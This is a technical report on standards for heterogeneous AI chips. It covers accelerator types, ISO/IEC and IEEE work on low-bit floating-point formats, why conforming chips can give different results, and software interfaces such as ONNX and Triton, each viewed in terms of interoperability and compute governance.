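# Standards for heterogeneous AI hardware, and what they can do for interoperability, compute governance and safety

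## The kinds of AI chip and the standards that describe them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that speeds up the calculations used to train and run AI models. Several companies make these chips, each with its own designs and software, so a model that runs well on one company's chip usually needs more work to run well on another's. Hardware standards are meant to reduce these differences. Some define terms, and others specify how parts connect, how to measure speed or how to protect a chip's secrets. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write some standards jointly, and engineering societies and industry groups write others. Engineers and buyers are the main users, but governments also have an interest because some regulate AI partly through its chips.

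### One matrix multiplication on four kinds of chip

Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a grid of numbers $A$ by a grid $B$ gives a grid $C$, in which each entry is a sum of products:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

Multiplying two square grids of numbers with $n$ rows takes about $2n^3$ floating-point operations (FLOP), or about 137 billion when $n = 4{,}096$. The individual products don't depend on each other, so a chip can compute as many at once as it has multipliers. The kinds of chip differ mainly in how many multipliers they have and how they keep them supplied with numbers.

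A CPU (central processing unit), the general-purpose processor in every computer, computes the multiplication in loops. Each core fetches a stretch of numbers from $A$ and a matching stretch from $B$, multiplies perhaps 16 pairs with one instruction, adds the results to running totals and repeats. A server CPU has dozens of cores, sometimes a few hundred. Much of its silicon is used for caches and for logic that predicts what a program will do next. These help with irregular code, such as an operating system, but do little for a calculation as regular as this one.

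A GPU (graphics processing unit) divides $C$ into tiles and assigns each tile to one of its many small processors. A large data-centre GPU has more than a hundred of these. Each processor copies the matching pieces of $A$ and $B$ into memory on the chip, where special circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. The processors are programmable, so an existing GPU can run new types of model. The drawback is that the chip uses much of its power to move numbers and manage threads.

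An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has a fixed layout designed for one family of tasks. Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) and Amazon's Trainium both multiply matrices in a systolic array, which is a grid of simple cells. The chip loads numbers from one matrix into the grid, one per cell, then streams the other matrix through it. Each cell multiplies the incoming number by the one it holds, adds the product to a partial sum from its neighbour and passes the new sum on. Finished entries of the product matrix come out at the edge. The cells don't have to go back to memory between steps, which saves time and power. But a matrix smaller than the grid leaves cells idle, and the software works best when the matrix sizes are known in advance. Edelsohn, Richards and Wong note in *Unlocking AI Potential* that Google's XLA compiler prepares a program for particular input shapes and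 has to recompile it when the shapes change.

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuit an engineer can change after manufacture. It contains many logic blocks and small multipliers, which the engineer connects by loading a configuration file. For matrix multiplication, the engineer might lay out a small systolic array with exactly the bit width the model needs, and later replace it with a different circuit. The adjustable wiring takes up space and slows signals, so an FPGA has room for fewer multipliers than an ASIC and runs at a lower clock speed. Edelsohn and colleagues consider FPGAs suitable for prototypes and for algorithms that have to adapt.

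These labels overlap. Edelsohn and colleagues list TPUs and ASICs as separate kinds of accelerator, although a TPU is an ASIC. The matrix circuits inside a modern GPU are also about as specialised as anything in a TPU.

### The mix of chips in 2026

GPUs do most of the world's AI work, and most of them come from Nvidia. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, put its share of the accelerator market at about 90% in August. The two figures probably measure different things. A TPU that Google installs in its own data centre adds to the world's computing power, but a count of sales can miss it because Google doesn't sell it.

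That omission matters a lot, because Google's TPUs are the largest exception to Nvidia's dominance. The research institute Epoch AI compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, with Nvidia's H100 GPU as the unit. On this scale, one seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to *AI Chip Sales*. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google has the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that TPUs make up the largest share of Google's computing power. These estimates are based on revenue, prices and press reports. For most of them, the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is about twice the bottom, and Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's Trainium.

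Nvidia's competitors are gaining ground. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips now make up more than half of the Chinese market, with Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's T-Head all taking a larger role. According to Huxiu, quarterly data-centre revenue at AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, more than doubled to $6.7 billion. Huxiu also cites a Jon Peddie Research count of about 150 companies with more than 200 AI chip designs in development. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* describes customers who were turning to smaller rivals even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026.

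Nearly all of these accelerators still work alongside CPUs, which feed them data and run the operating system. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes Nvidia's most common recent product as a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Epoch AI's chip counts don't include FPGAs, which are used in AI mostly for prototypes and for specialised jobs that need a fast, predictable response.

### From framework to firmware

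Several layers of software lie between the line of code that calls for a matrix multiplication and the circuits that perform it. The top layer is the framework, a library such as PyTorch or JAX in which researchers write their models. A model in a framework is a network of operators, each of which specifies a mathematical step, such as a matrix multiplication, but not how a chip should do it. A kernel is the program that carries out an operator on a particular chip. The same operator needs quite different kernels to cut a matrix into tiles for a GPU and to stream it through a systolic array.

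Edelsohn and colleagues describe two ways PyTorch maps operators to kernels. In eager mode, it calls a ready-made kernel for each operator in turn, often from a library that the chip's maker has tuned, such as Nvidia's cuDNN. In graph mode, a compiler collects the operators into a graph, merges or simplifies steps where it can, and generates kernels for the chip. JAX passes its programs to XLA, which can produce code for CPUs, GPUs and TPUs.

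The driver sits below the kernels. It reserves memory on the chip and queues work for it. The firmware, at the bottom, is code on the device itself that starts the device up and manages its power. On many chips, the firmware also checks whether other code carries the maker's signature.

Edelsohn and colleagues call the paths from model to hardware "very fragmented and parochial". Two of the group, Richards and Wong, belong to the UXL Foundation, an industry group that promotes open programming tools for accelerators, so they have an interest in saying so. But their guide supports the claim, listing well over half a dozen routes by which PyTorch alone can reach a chip. Regulators and safety teams need to consider which layer a control sits in. A filter in the framework's code can run wherever the framework runs, but whoever controls the machine can remove it. A usage counter in firmware is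 harder to remove, but exists only on chips whose maker has included it.

### Kinds of standard

People use the word "standard" for documents with very different purposes, and a regulator can rely on some much more than others.

A vocabulary defines terms, so there is nothing in it to test a chip against. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of machine learning computing devices* (2024), or TR 17903, is partly a vocabulary. An interface specification defines what one component must accept or produce so that another can work with it, and a laboratory can test whether a product conforms. IEEE 754, from the engineering society IEEE, is an interface specification for floating-point numbers. It specifies the exact pattern of bits that represents each value.

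A benchmark produces a measurement. IEEE 2937, for example, defines performance metrics for AI computing devices in both training and inference (running a finished model). A buyer can use it to compare two chips, but the number has no legal meaning until somebody sets an upper limit. A security requirement describes what an attacker must be unable to do, such as read the keys inside a chip. Testing this is much harder than measuring performance, because an assessor has to think of attacks that the designers did not.

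CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, is a de facto standard. Developers wrote their software for it because they had Nvidia's chips, not because a committee had adopted it. Rival chipmakers now offer translation tools or alternatives. Nvidia can change CUDA whenever it likes, so a government that wrote CUDA into a rule would let Nvidia control part of what the rule requires.

### Compute governance

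Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and computation it needs. Advanced chips are physical and expensive, and few companies make or own them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Existing measures include export controls on chips and legal duties that begin when a developer uses more than a set amount of computation. The American export controls show how much can depend on a technical definition. Nvidia made variants of its A100 and H100, the A800 and H800, that complied with the rules for China until a revision in October 2023 banned them too. It then sold a much weaker chip there, the H20, from February 2024 until a further ban in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chips for China made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales while their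 export was legal.

Mixed hardware raises two questions for this kind of regulation. The first is whether common standards can make a rule enforceable on any manufacturer's chips. If Nvidia supplies three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, a check that works only on Nvidia's chips misses the other two-fifths, and developers can avoid the check by using other chips. The second is whether standards can make safety measures work across different chips. A company may test a model and its safeguards on GPUs and then serve the model to the public on TPUs, and it needs some reason to believe that the test results still apply.

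### What TR 17903 contains

The most direct attempt by ISO and IEC to describe AI hardware in common terms is TR 17903, a technical report they published in May 2024. Its stated purpose is to survey the terminology and characteristics of machine learning (ML) computing devices, along with existing ways of setting those characteristics to improve performance. Technical reports give information and impose no requirements on manufacturers. Regulators could still borrow the report's terms, so their suitability for regulation is worth checking.

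ISO/IEC defines an ML computing device as a "computing device that can be specifically used for accelerating machine learning computing". According to a note, such a device often includes its own enabling software. The definition depends on what a device can do and does not sort devices by type. The list of abbreviations has entries for GPU and NPU (neural-network processing unit) but none for ASIC, FPGA or TPU. The broad wording keeps the definition from going out of date but leaves its boundary vague. A gaming GPU seems to qualify, for instance. Epoch AI excludes gaming GPUs from its counts, though it acknowledges that some AI practitioners use them. A law that adopted the definition would need its own threshold to exclude ordinary computers.

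Two other terms would cause problems if a rule used them. A device in TR 17903 can be "logical", meaning it may be a whole physical device, part of one or a set of several, so the number of devices may differ from the number of chips. Heterogeneous computing is defined as a system with "more than one kind of processor or cores". Nvidia's rack of GPUs and CPUs clearly qualifies. A data centre that combines Nvidia's GPUs with AMD's may or may not qualify, depending on how one reads "kind", even though a mixture of makers is what complicates enforcement.

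Clause 6 goes through nine characteristics of a device:

- datatypes, the number formats that it can process
- ML operators
- memory access and addressing
- scheduling, which controls when each activity runs
- topologies, the structure of the communication paths
- streams, the sequences of jobs that wait for execution
- buffering, temporary storage that evens out differences in speed
- caches, which keep frequently used data close at hand
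- data exchange

Each has a general description and a discussion of effectiveness and efficiency. The introduction also mentions virtualization, which lets several users share a chip, but clause 6 has no heading for it. Clause 6 also has no heading for a device's identity, its security or a record of its use, the characteristics a regulator would most want described.

A safety team learns little from the statement that a chip "supports" a datatype, because the chip may rely on software workarounds to handle it. For example, a device with 16-bit registers can't directly process a 64-bit number. Its software may convert the number to a lower precision, or split it into parts and process them one after another. ISO/IEC warns that such workarounds can reduce accuracy or slow processing.

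As of 2024, no normative international standard specified a common set of operators. Individual makers had their own sets, such as Nvidia's in CUDA and Huawei's in its equivalent, CANN. These differ in which functions they contain, how a programmer calls them and sometimes what similar functions mean. ISO/IEC expects merging the sets to be difficult. Some operators would probably fail on some hardware, a general set might run more slowly than a specialised one, and maintaining it could take a massive effort because each maker keeps changing its own set. Money could solve much of the speed and upkeep problem. The differences in meaning are more worrying for safety, since a model that moves to another chip may call an operator with a familiar name and get slightly different behaviour.

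TR 17903 also cautions that a device's raw speed in floating-point operations per second does not reliably represent its performance on real tasks. It regards actual throughput, such as sentences or images processed per second, as better evidence. This complicates compute governance, which mostly counts operations, because throughput depends on the model as well as the chip.

### Working group 5

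ISO/IEC assigns TR 17903 to working group 5, on "computational approaches and computational characteristics of AI systems". The group is part of subcommittee 42, which handles AI within JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 5* lists two more publications from the group, neither of them mainly about hardware. One covers measuring how well models classify things, and the other covers the main computational approaches in AI.

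The group's newest document is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (TS 42112, June 2026). A technical specification ("TS") can contain requirements, but this one offers guidance. It covers ways to divide training among many devices, reduce the communication between them, save checkpoints and detect failures, and its worked example is a recommendation system for an online shop. It adopts the terms of TR 17903. The group has described chips without setting requirements for them, and its advice on training explicitly excludes the acceleration mechanisms inside the device. The clause closest to a regulator's concerns covers continuous monitoring and anomaly detection, but because the document is about efficiency, the clause is presumably meant to keep training running smoothly.

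ISO/IEC registered the project on 18 June 2024, so this fairly uncontroversial guidance took two years. Nvidia released two flagship chips in that time, the B200 and the B300. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that would multiply it by about eleven in two years. A standard that named particular chips or speeds would be hard to keep current, which may be one reason the group writes in such general terms.

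IEEE is drafting P3142, a recommended practice on distributed training and inference for large models. It overlaps with TS 42112 and adds performance indicators. In May 2026 ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) renewed a temporary group on neuromorphic computing, which uses circuits modelled on nerve cells and which TR 17903 does not define.

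## Number formats and arithmetic

Datatypes are the first of the nine characteristics in TR 17903, and the oldest standard for AI hardware, IEEE 754, covers them. Its first version dates from 1985, and most processors follow at least part of it. AI chips now use number formats with far fewer bits than engineers had in mind in 1985, and chipmakers have not all shortened them in the same way.

### How a chip stores a number

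Floating-point numbers are scientific notation in binary. Each has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a significand that holds its digits. In binary16, the 16-bit format of IEEE 754, the sign takes one bit, the exponent five and the significand ten. An ordinary number has the value

$$(-1)^S \times 2^{E-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{T}{1024}\right)$$

where $S$, $E$ and $T$ are the contents of the three fields, read as whole numbers. For example, 6.5 is $1.625 \times 2^2$, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 17 and its significand field holds 640. The 1 in front of the fraction is the same for every ordinary number, so the chip doesn't store it, and ten stored bits give eleven bits of precision. A few bit patterns have special meanings. They stand for the two infinities, a positive and a negative zero, NaN ("not a number", the result of dividing zero by zero) and subnormals,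 which are very small numbers without the leading 1.

Most exact results don't fit into a number format, so a chip has to round them. IEEE 754 requires the chip to act as if it had computed the exact result and rounded it once, normally to the nearest value in the format. If two values are equally near, the chip takes the one whose last bit is 0. According to IEEE (2019), the input data, the sequence of operations and the destination formats completely determine the result. Two conforming chips that add the same pair of 16-bit numbers therefore get the same 16 bits.

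This guarantee is strong, but it covers only individual operations. IEEE hoped that whole programs would one day give identical results on all conforming systems, and acknowledged that this also depends on how programming languages control the order of calculation.

### From 32 bits to four

Early deep learning used the 32-bit format. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) describes how developers then moved to 16, 8 and even 4 bits, and at each step got more capable models for the same training and running time. Part of the gain comes from the chip having far less data to move. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 53 at 4.25 bits. The multipliers also shrink, because a simple circuit that multiplies two $p$-bit significands adds up about $p^2$ one-bit products,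 which is 121 for binary16 and 16 for an 8-bit format with four bits of precision.

With so few bits, a designer has to trade range against precision. Binary16 turned out to have too little range for training, and Google's TPUs introduced bfloat16, which has the same exponent field as the 32-bit format and a much shorter significand. The usual names for smaller formats show how many bits go to the exponent and the significand. E4M3, for instance, has a sign bit, four exponent bits and three stored significand bits (M stands for "mantissa", an older word for the significand).

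| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| binary16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| E5M2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| E4M3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| E2M1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The 8-bit values in the table come from the formats of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes open hardware specifications. Nvidia, Intel and Arm have built hardware that broadly follows these formats. AMD, Graphcore and Qualcomm backed a different pair of 8-bit formats, also named E5M2 and E4M3, and Tesla designed a third family with an adjustable exponent. The byte 01000000 stands for 2 in OCP's E4M3 but 1 in the AMD, Graphcore and Qualcomm version. A program that copied weights from a chip using OCP's version to one using the other, without converting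 them, would halve nearly all of them, and the programmer could not tell from the format's name that conversion was needed.

### Microscaling formats and NVFP4

A 4-bit number in the E2M1 format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. That's too coarse for a model whose weights vary in size by factors of thousands. Letting a group of numbers share a scale factor solves this. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023) set out such formats in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* on behalf of AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

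In the 4-bit version, MXFP4, a block contains 32 elements and one 8-bit scale, which is always a power of two. The block therefore takes $8 + 32 \times 4 = 136$ bits, or 4.25 bits per element. To set the scale, the chip takes the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the block's largest value and divides that power by 4, the largest power of two in E2M1. It then divides every value in the block by the scale and rounds each result to the nearest E2M1 value.

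Suppose the largest value in a block is 14. The largest power of two below it is 8, so the scale is 2. Dividing 14 by 2 gives 7, which is out of range, so the chip stores 6 and the 14 becomes 12. A 3 in the same block is stored exactly, as 1.5 times 2, and a 0.3 becomes zero. Some developers round the scale up instead to avoid clipping the largest value. In this block, the scale would then be 4 and the 14 would become 16. Rouhani and colleagues allow this, since they leave detailed algorithms for computing the scale outside the specification.

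Nvidia helped write the microscaling specification and then designed a 4-bit format of its own, NVFP4. It has the same E2M1 elements, but its blocks contain only 16 of them, and the scale is an E4M3 number, which can take values between the powers of two. A further 32-bit scale applies to the whole tensor (the full grid of numbers). If the software aims to place the block's largest value at 6, and ignoring the tensor's scale, the three numbers fare as follows:

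| Original value | MXFP4, standard rule | MXFP4, scale rounded up | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 16 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.375 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NVFP4 uses about 4.5 bits per element. This is consistent with Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*, which says a model needs about 1/3.5 as much memory in NVFP4 as at 16 bits. Nvidia also reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, lost 1% or less in accuracy on tests compared with 8-bit numbers. In a training experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, Nvidia found that MXFP4 needed about 36% more training text to match NVFP4. Nvidia sells the chips that run NVFP4, so independent comparisons would be useful, but NVFP4's smaller blocks and finer scales should help for the reasons the example shows.

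NVFP4 is a step backwards for interoperability. A scale of 2.25 has no equivalent in MXFP4, so a model stored in NVFP4 must be rounded again before it can run in MXFP4 on a rival's chip. The microscaling formats have spread further. Modular's *MXFormat*, part of a compiler's documentation, describes how AMD's CDNA4 chips and Nvidia's chips both run them, using different instructions. But a chipmaker can comply with the standard by supporting any subset of the formats, so two compliant chips might have none in common. A buyer or regulator would need to ask for formats by name.

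### The P3109 draft

IEEE started project P3109 in February 2023 to standardize these small formats. IEEE says the project is needed because makers build machine learning systems on inconsistent assumptions, which make it harder to reuse hardware, software and training data. The working draft is IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2023), which reached version 4.0 in June 2026.

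The draft defines a whole family of formats through four parameters:

- the width in bits, at least three
- the precision, meaning the number of significand bits including the one the chip doesn't store
- whether the format has negative numbers
- whether it has infinities

Binary8p4se, for example, is 8 bits wide with a precision of 4, signed, and "extended", meaning that it includes infinities. These parameters allow 30 formats at 8 bits alone. Fitzgibbon and colleagues, who edit the draft, say that no maker could practically speed up all of them, and they expect makers to use the draft as a catalogue of exact definitions. A conforming system must supply two 8-bit formats, one 4-bit format, and at least one of binary16, bfloat16 and binary32.

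Because formats this small have few bit patterns, each has only one zero and one NaN, which takes the place of negative zero. IEEE 754 has two zeros and many NaNs. The new formats are therefore slightly incompatible with chips already on sale. Every pattern that encodes a nonzero number in OCP's E2M1 encodes exactly half that number in the required 4-bit format, and E2M1's pattern for negative zero now encodes NaN. Fitzgibbon and colleagues acknowledge that some 8-bit formats also differ by a factor of two. They expect shared scale factors to compensate in most cases, but with more complicated code.

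#### Rounding, overflow and errors

A programmer chooses a rounding mode and a saturation mode for each operation. The rounding modes include the usual ones (to nearest, up, down and toward zero), rounding to odd, and three variants of stochastic rounding. In stochastic rounding, the chip rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. This is useful in training. Suppose neighbouring values are 0.125 apart and each training step should raise a weight by 0.01. Rounding to nearest discards every step, while stochastic rounding raises the weight by 0.125 about one time in twelve, which is right on average. The random bits are an explicit input, so anyone who has recorded them can reproduce the result.

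The saturation mode determines what happens to results that are too large for the format. The largest finite number in Binary8p4se is 224. Two of the three modes convert a result of 300 to 224, but they differ in whether they preserve a true infinity. The third mode converts 300 to infinity when rounding to nearest.

An example from IEEE shows how a number format without infinities can make a language model give weight to words it should ignore. A model hides certain words by adding negative infinity to their scores, which gives them no weight because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. In an 8-bit format without infinities, the software has to use a number such as −240 instead. If a visible word's score is −224, the gap between the two is only 16. That is normally enough, since $e^{-16}$ is about one ten-millionth and rounds to zero. But software often multiplies the scores by a constant. If the constant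 is 0.1, the gap shrinks to 1.6, and the hidden word gets $e^{-1.6}$, or about a fifth, of the visible word's weight. The program reports no error, and a developer who had tested the model in a format with infinities would have no reason to expect the problem.

Under P3109, operations report errors only through their results. IEEE 754 lets a chip raise a flag or interrupt the program on an error such as division by zero. These signals take a lot of resources on an accelerator with thousands of multipliers, so P3109 omits them, and division by zero returns NaN. A NaN spreads through later calculations, so it is easy to notice but hard to trace to its source.

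#### Approximate operations and the kappa measure

Some chips take shortcuts, such as treating subnormals as zero. The draft permits this if the maker gives the approximate operation a different name and declares a number, kappa (κ), for its largest error. Kappa counts steps along the list of values that the format can represent:

$$\kappa = \max_x \; \#\{\text{representable values from the exact result to the chip's result}\}$$

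The count includes the chip's result but not the exact one, so a chip that is never off by more than one neighbour has a kappa of 1. IEEE gives the example of an exponential function that replaces each of the seven positive subnormals in Binary8p4se with zero or the smallest positive normal number. The result is at worst four steps off, so kappa is 4. A chip that returns NaN where it shouldn't must declare a kappa of NaN.

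A laboratory could check these claims completely for simple operations on small formats. Two 8-bit inputs have only 65,536 combinations, which a computer can try in well under a second. For longer calculations, kappa may be useless. IEEE's example of an approximate dot product (multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair, then add up the products) has a kappa of $2^{32} - 2^{24} - 1$ over all inputs, which allows almost any finite 32-bit answer. The maker can declare a tighter figure for a limited set of inputs, but doesn't have to.

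#### Machine-checked definitions

The mathematics behind the draft has been checked unusually thoroughly. Fitzgibbon and colleagues generate the definitions of operations from a formal specification, and a computer has checked around 500 theorems about it. The specification also runs as a program, so a test laboratory can use it to produce correct answers and compare a chip's results against them. *FLoPS* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) models the draft separately in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The modelling revealed several errors in the draft, which the working group then fixed. It also showed that a known technique for splitting numbers loses some of its proven properties when a format has only one bit of precision, so programmers can't assume that old numerical methods carry over. All of these proofs are about the definitions, so testing is still needed to establish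 whether a particular chip follows them.

#### Status and adoption

P3109 is not yet a standard. The IEEE Standards Association lists it as an active project with no approved document. Version 4.0 of the draft must not be used for conformance purposes, and its list of people who voted on it is still blank. Fitzgibbon and colleagues cite a version 4.1 from September 2026. IEEE's comparison of 8-bit formats lists chips that implement the rival families but none that implements P3109. Software versions exist, including *Floating-Point Types Consistent with P3109*, a package from the draft's chief editor, Jeffrey Sarnoff, which carries a warning that the formats may still change. Still, the draft's contributors include engineers who worked on the microscaling specification for Intel and Nvidia, so chipmakers at least know the draft well.

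### Why conforming chips disagree

Suppose that every chip did adopt the same formats and rounded each operation correctly. Their answers could still differ, because the order of additions matters. Binary16 has eleven bits of precision, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which lies exactly halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the rule for ties picks 2,048. Adding another 1 has the same result. But if the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 2,048 plus 2 is exactly 2,050:

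$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 \qquad\qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050$$

Mathematicians call this a failure of associativity. Both answers comply fully with IEEE 754.

The effect can be large in a long sum. When two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices are multiplied, each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products. If every product were 1, a chip that added them one by one in binary16 would stop increasing the total at 2,048. A chip that added them in pairs, then added those sums in pairs, and so on, would get the correct 4,096. Real weights are both positive and negative, and the errors are usually far smaller, but even a tiny difference can sometimes change which word a language model chooses.

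The width of the accumulator, the register that holds the running total, matters as well. With a 32-bit accumulator, $(2048 + 1) + 1$ comes to 2,050, which the chip can then store exactly in 16 bits. IEEE suggests an error bound for the dot product of two 8-element blocks in Binary8p4se with a binary16 accumulator:

$$|D - \tilde D| \le \frac{|D|}{16} + 0.003637 \sum_{i=1}^{8} |x_i y_i|$$

Here $D$ is the true answer and $\tilde D$ is the chip's answer. The first term covers the final rounding to 8 bits, and the second covers the seven additions, whatever their order. The constant grows with the number of additions. For 4,096 products it is about 6.8, which is too large to be useful because it allows an error greater than the combined size of all the products. With a 32-bit accumulator, the constant falls to about 0.00026.

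Fused operations can also make results differ. A fused multiply-add computes $x \times y + z$ and rounds only at the end. In binary16, $49 \times 49$ is 2,401, which rounds to 2,400, so a chip that rounds the product before subtracting 2,400 gets 0, while a fused operation gives 1. The compiler often chooses which to use, so the same program can give different answers on the same chip after a software update.

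None of the three format documents fully settles the internal precision or order of operations for dot products. IEEE 754 recommends that languages offer sums and dot products, but implementations "may associate in any order or evaluate in any wider format". Rouhani and colleagues call both the internal precision and the order "implementation-defined". P3109 defines the dot product as the exact sum, rounded once, so the order does not matter. But it does not require conforming systems to supply the dot product, even though matrix multiplication consists of dot products.

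### Should a standard fix the order too?

If chips followed a common rule for sums, an inspector could verify part of a company's calculation by repeating it on another maker's chip and expecting exactly the same bits. Without such a rule, the inspector has to accept small differences, and a company could try to hide cheating within them. Safety teams would also not need to test a model twice if it gave identical outputs on two chips.

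Chip makers object that a fixed order of addition could slow their hardware. A systolic array adds products in sequence, while a GPU can split a long sum among its processors. An order that suits one design would force the other to rearrange its work or wait for slow parts to finish. A fixed order would also limit later improvements, since new kernels often gain speed by dividing the work differently. IEEE 754's introduction acknowledges that efficiency and portability can conflict. The slowdown would depend on the chip and the order, and makers would presumably fight over whose order to adopt.

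Requiring the exact sum, as P3109 defines it, avoids that dispute but needs wider accumulators. The width depends heavily on the format. In MXFP4, each product of two elements is a multiple of 0.25 and no larger than 36, so the exact sum of 32 products fits in a 14-bit integer. This takes little hardware, and the order of addition within a block would no longer matter. Adding up different blocks is much harder because their scales span a huge range. An exact total could need more than 500 bits, as it could for bfloat16. A standard could reasonably require exact sums within small blocks and use another rule for the rest.

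One such rule would have makers disclose the order of additions, accumulator width and fused steps of each matrix operation. An inspector could then emulate these operations in software on a different chip. Emulation would be slow, but fast enough for an inspector who only checks samples, and the makers' own chips would lose no speed. The disclosure would have to cover kernels and compilers as well as hardware, and makers would need to revise it whenever an update changed how the software divides a sum.

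## Software interfaces between models and chips

The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on the kernel, and the choice of kernel depends on the software between the model's framework and the chip. Several groups have tried to create a common interface so that developers don't have to adapt their code to each chip. They disagree about which level of the software stack the interface should be at, and the choice affects how much a regulator or safety team could see there.

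### One calculation on three chips

Consider a small part of a model that multiplies a grid of inputs $X$ by a grid of weights $W$, adds a bias $b$ and replaces negative results with zero:

$$Y = \max(0,\; XW + b)$$

A simple neural network layer takes one line of code in PyTorch. PyTorch breaks that line into three operators: a matrix multiplication, an addition and ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

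On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, can leave the multiplication to Nvidia's own library and merge the addition and ReLU into one kernel, which avoids writing the sum to memory and reading it back. TorchInductor writes this kernel in Triton, a Python-like language that began at OpenAI. Triton's compiler converts the kernel to PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language (*Xe-Forge*, 2026). Triton then calls Nvidia's assembler, which turns the PTX into instructions for the particular chip, and the driver loads the finished program.

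PyTorch/XLA, the older route to Google's TPU, records the operators instead of running them immediately, then sends the whole graph to the XLA compiler. The compiler plans all three steps together and has to make a new plan whenever the input size changes. In October 2026 Google and Meta released the code for a replacement, TorchTPU, which can run each operator immediately, as PyTorch does on a GPU. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), a developer should only have to change "cuda" to "tpu" in the code, though a model designed around a GPU won't reach the TPU's full speed with that change alone.

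*Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's own inference chip, MTIA-2i, as a grid of 64 processing elements, each with two small general-purpose cores. The cores mostly issue commands to fixed-function units, one of which multiplies matrices while others do simple arithmetic or move data. Meta's compiler accepts the kind of Triton kernel that TorchInductor writes for a GPU and assigns each step to a unit. It must also plan how data moves through queues in the chip's local memory, which a GPU's hardware largely does itself.

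All three routes turn the same line of PyTorch into different instructions. A common interface could sit at several points between the PyTorch code and those instructions.

| Interface | What it fixes | Who controls it | Reach in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX | A file format for a model's graph, operators and datatypes | A community project under the Linux Foundation | Many chips, through software that reads the file |
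| StableHLO | The operators that a framework passes to a compiler | OpenXLA, a project that Google started | CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, through XLA |
| MLIR | Tools for building compilers | The open-source LLVM project | Any chip whose maker builds a compiler with it |
| OpenCL | A kernel language and the commands for running kernels | Khronos, an industry consortium | CPUs, GPUs, signal processors and some FPGAs |
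| SYCL | A way to write kernels in ordinary C++ | Khronos | CPUs and accelerators from several makers, often through OpenCL |
| Triton | A kernel language | An open-source project that OpenAI started | Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, MTIA-2i and several Chinese chips |
| CUDA | A kernel language, libraries and the commands for running kernels | Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs, and others after translation |

### Model files and compiler representations

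ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is the highest-level of these interfaces. A developer exports a trained model as a file, and the chip's software reads the model's graph of operators and supplies its own kernels. For the example above, the file would list the three operators and contain the values of $W$ and $b$, but leave the order of additions to the chip. ONNX concentrates on inference, so it offers little to a company that wants to move a training run.

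ONNX's maintainers have to add operators and datatypes as model designs change. Version 1.21.0 added 2-bit datatypes (Fehlner, *ONNX v1.21.0 Released*, 2026), and the 1.22.0 release notes list new operators for attention, the step in which a language model weighs the words in its input. If a model needs an operator that a chip's software doesn't yet support, the developer has to wait or build it from existing ones, which is usually slower.

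The 1.22.0 notes also correct the definition of an existing attention operator. Some models limit each word's score $s$ to a cap $c$ by computing $c \tanh(s/c)$. The old definition applied the cap after adding the negative infinity that hides a word, which turned negative infinity into $-c$. With a cap of 50, the hidden word's weight would normally be negligible but not exactly zero. The new definition applies the cap first. Chips whose software follows different definitions could run the same file slightly differently, even though each follows an official text.

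StableHLO is one level lower. A framework translates its own operators into StableHLO's more basic ones, so ReLU becomes "take the maximum of this number and zero". StableHLO can represent training as well as inference, because the gradient calculation (how much each weight contributed to the error) is also made up of operators in the graph. It is only useful on chips with a compiler that accepts it, and for most users that compiler is XLA.

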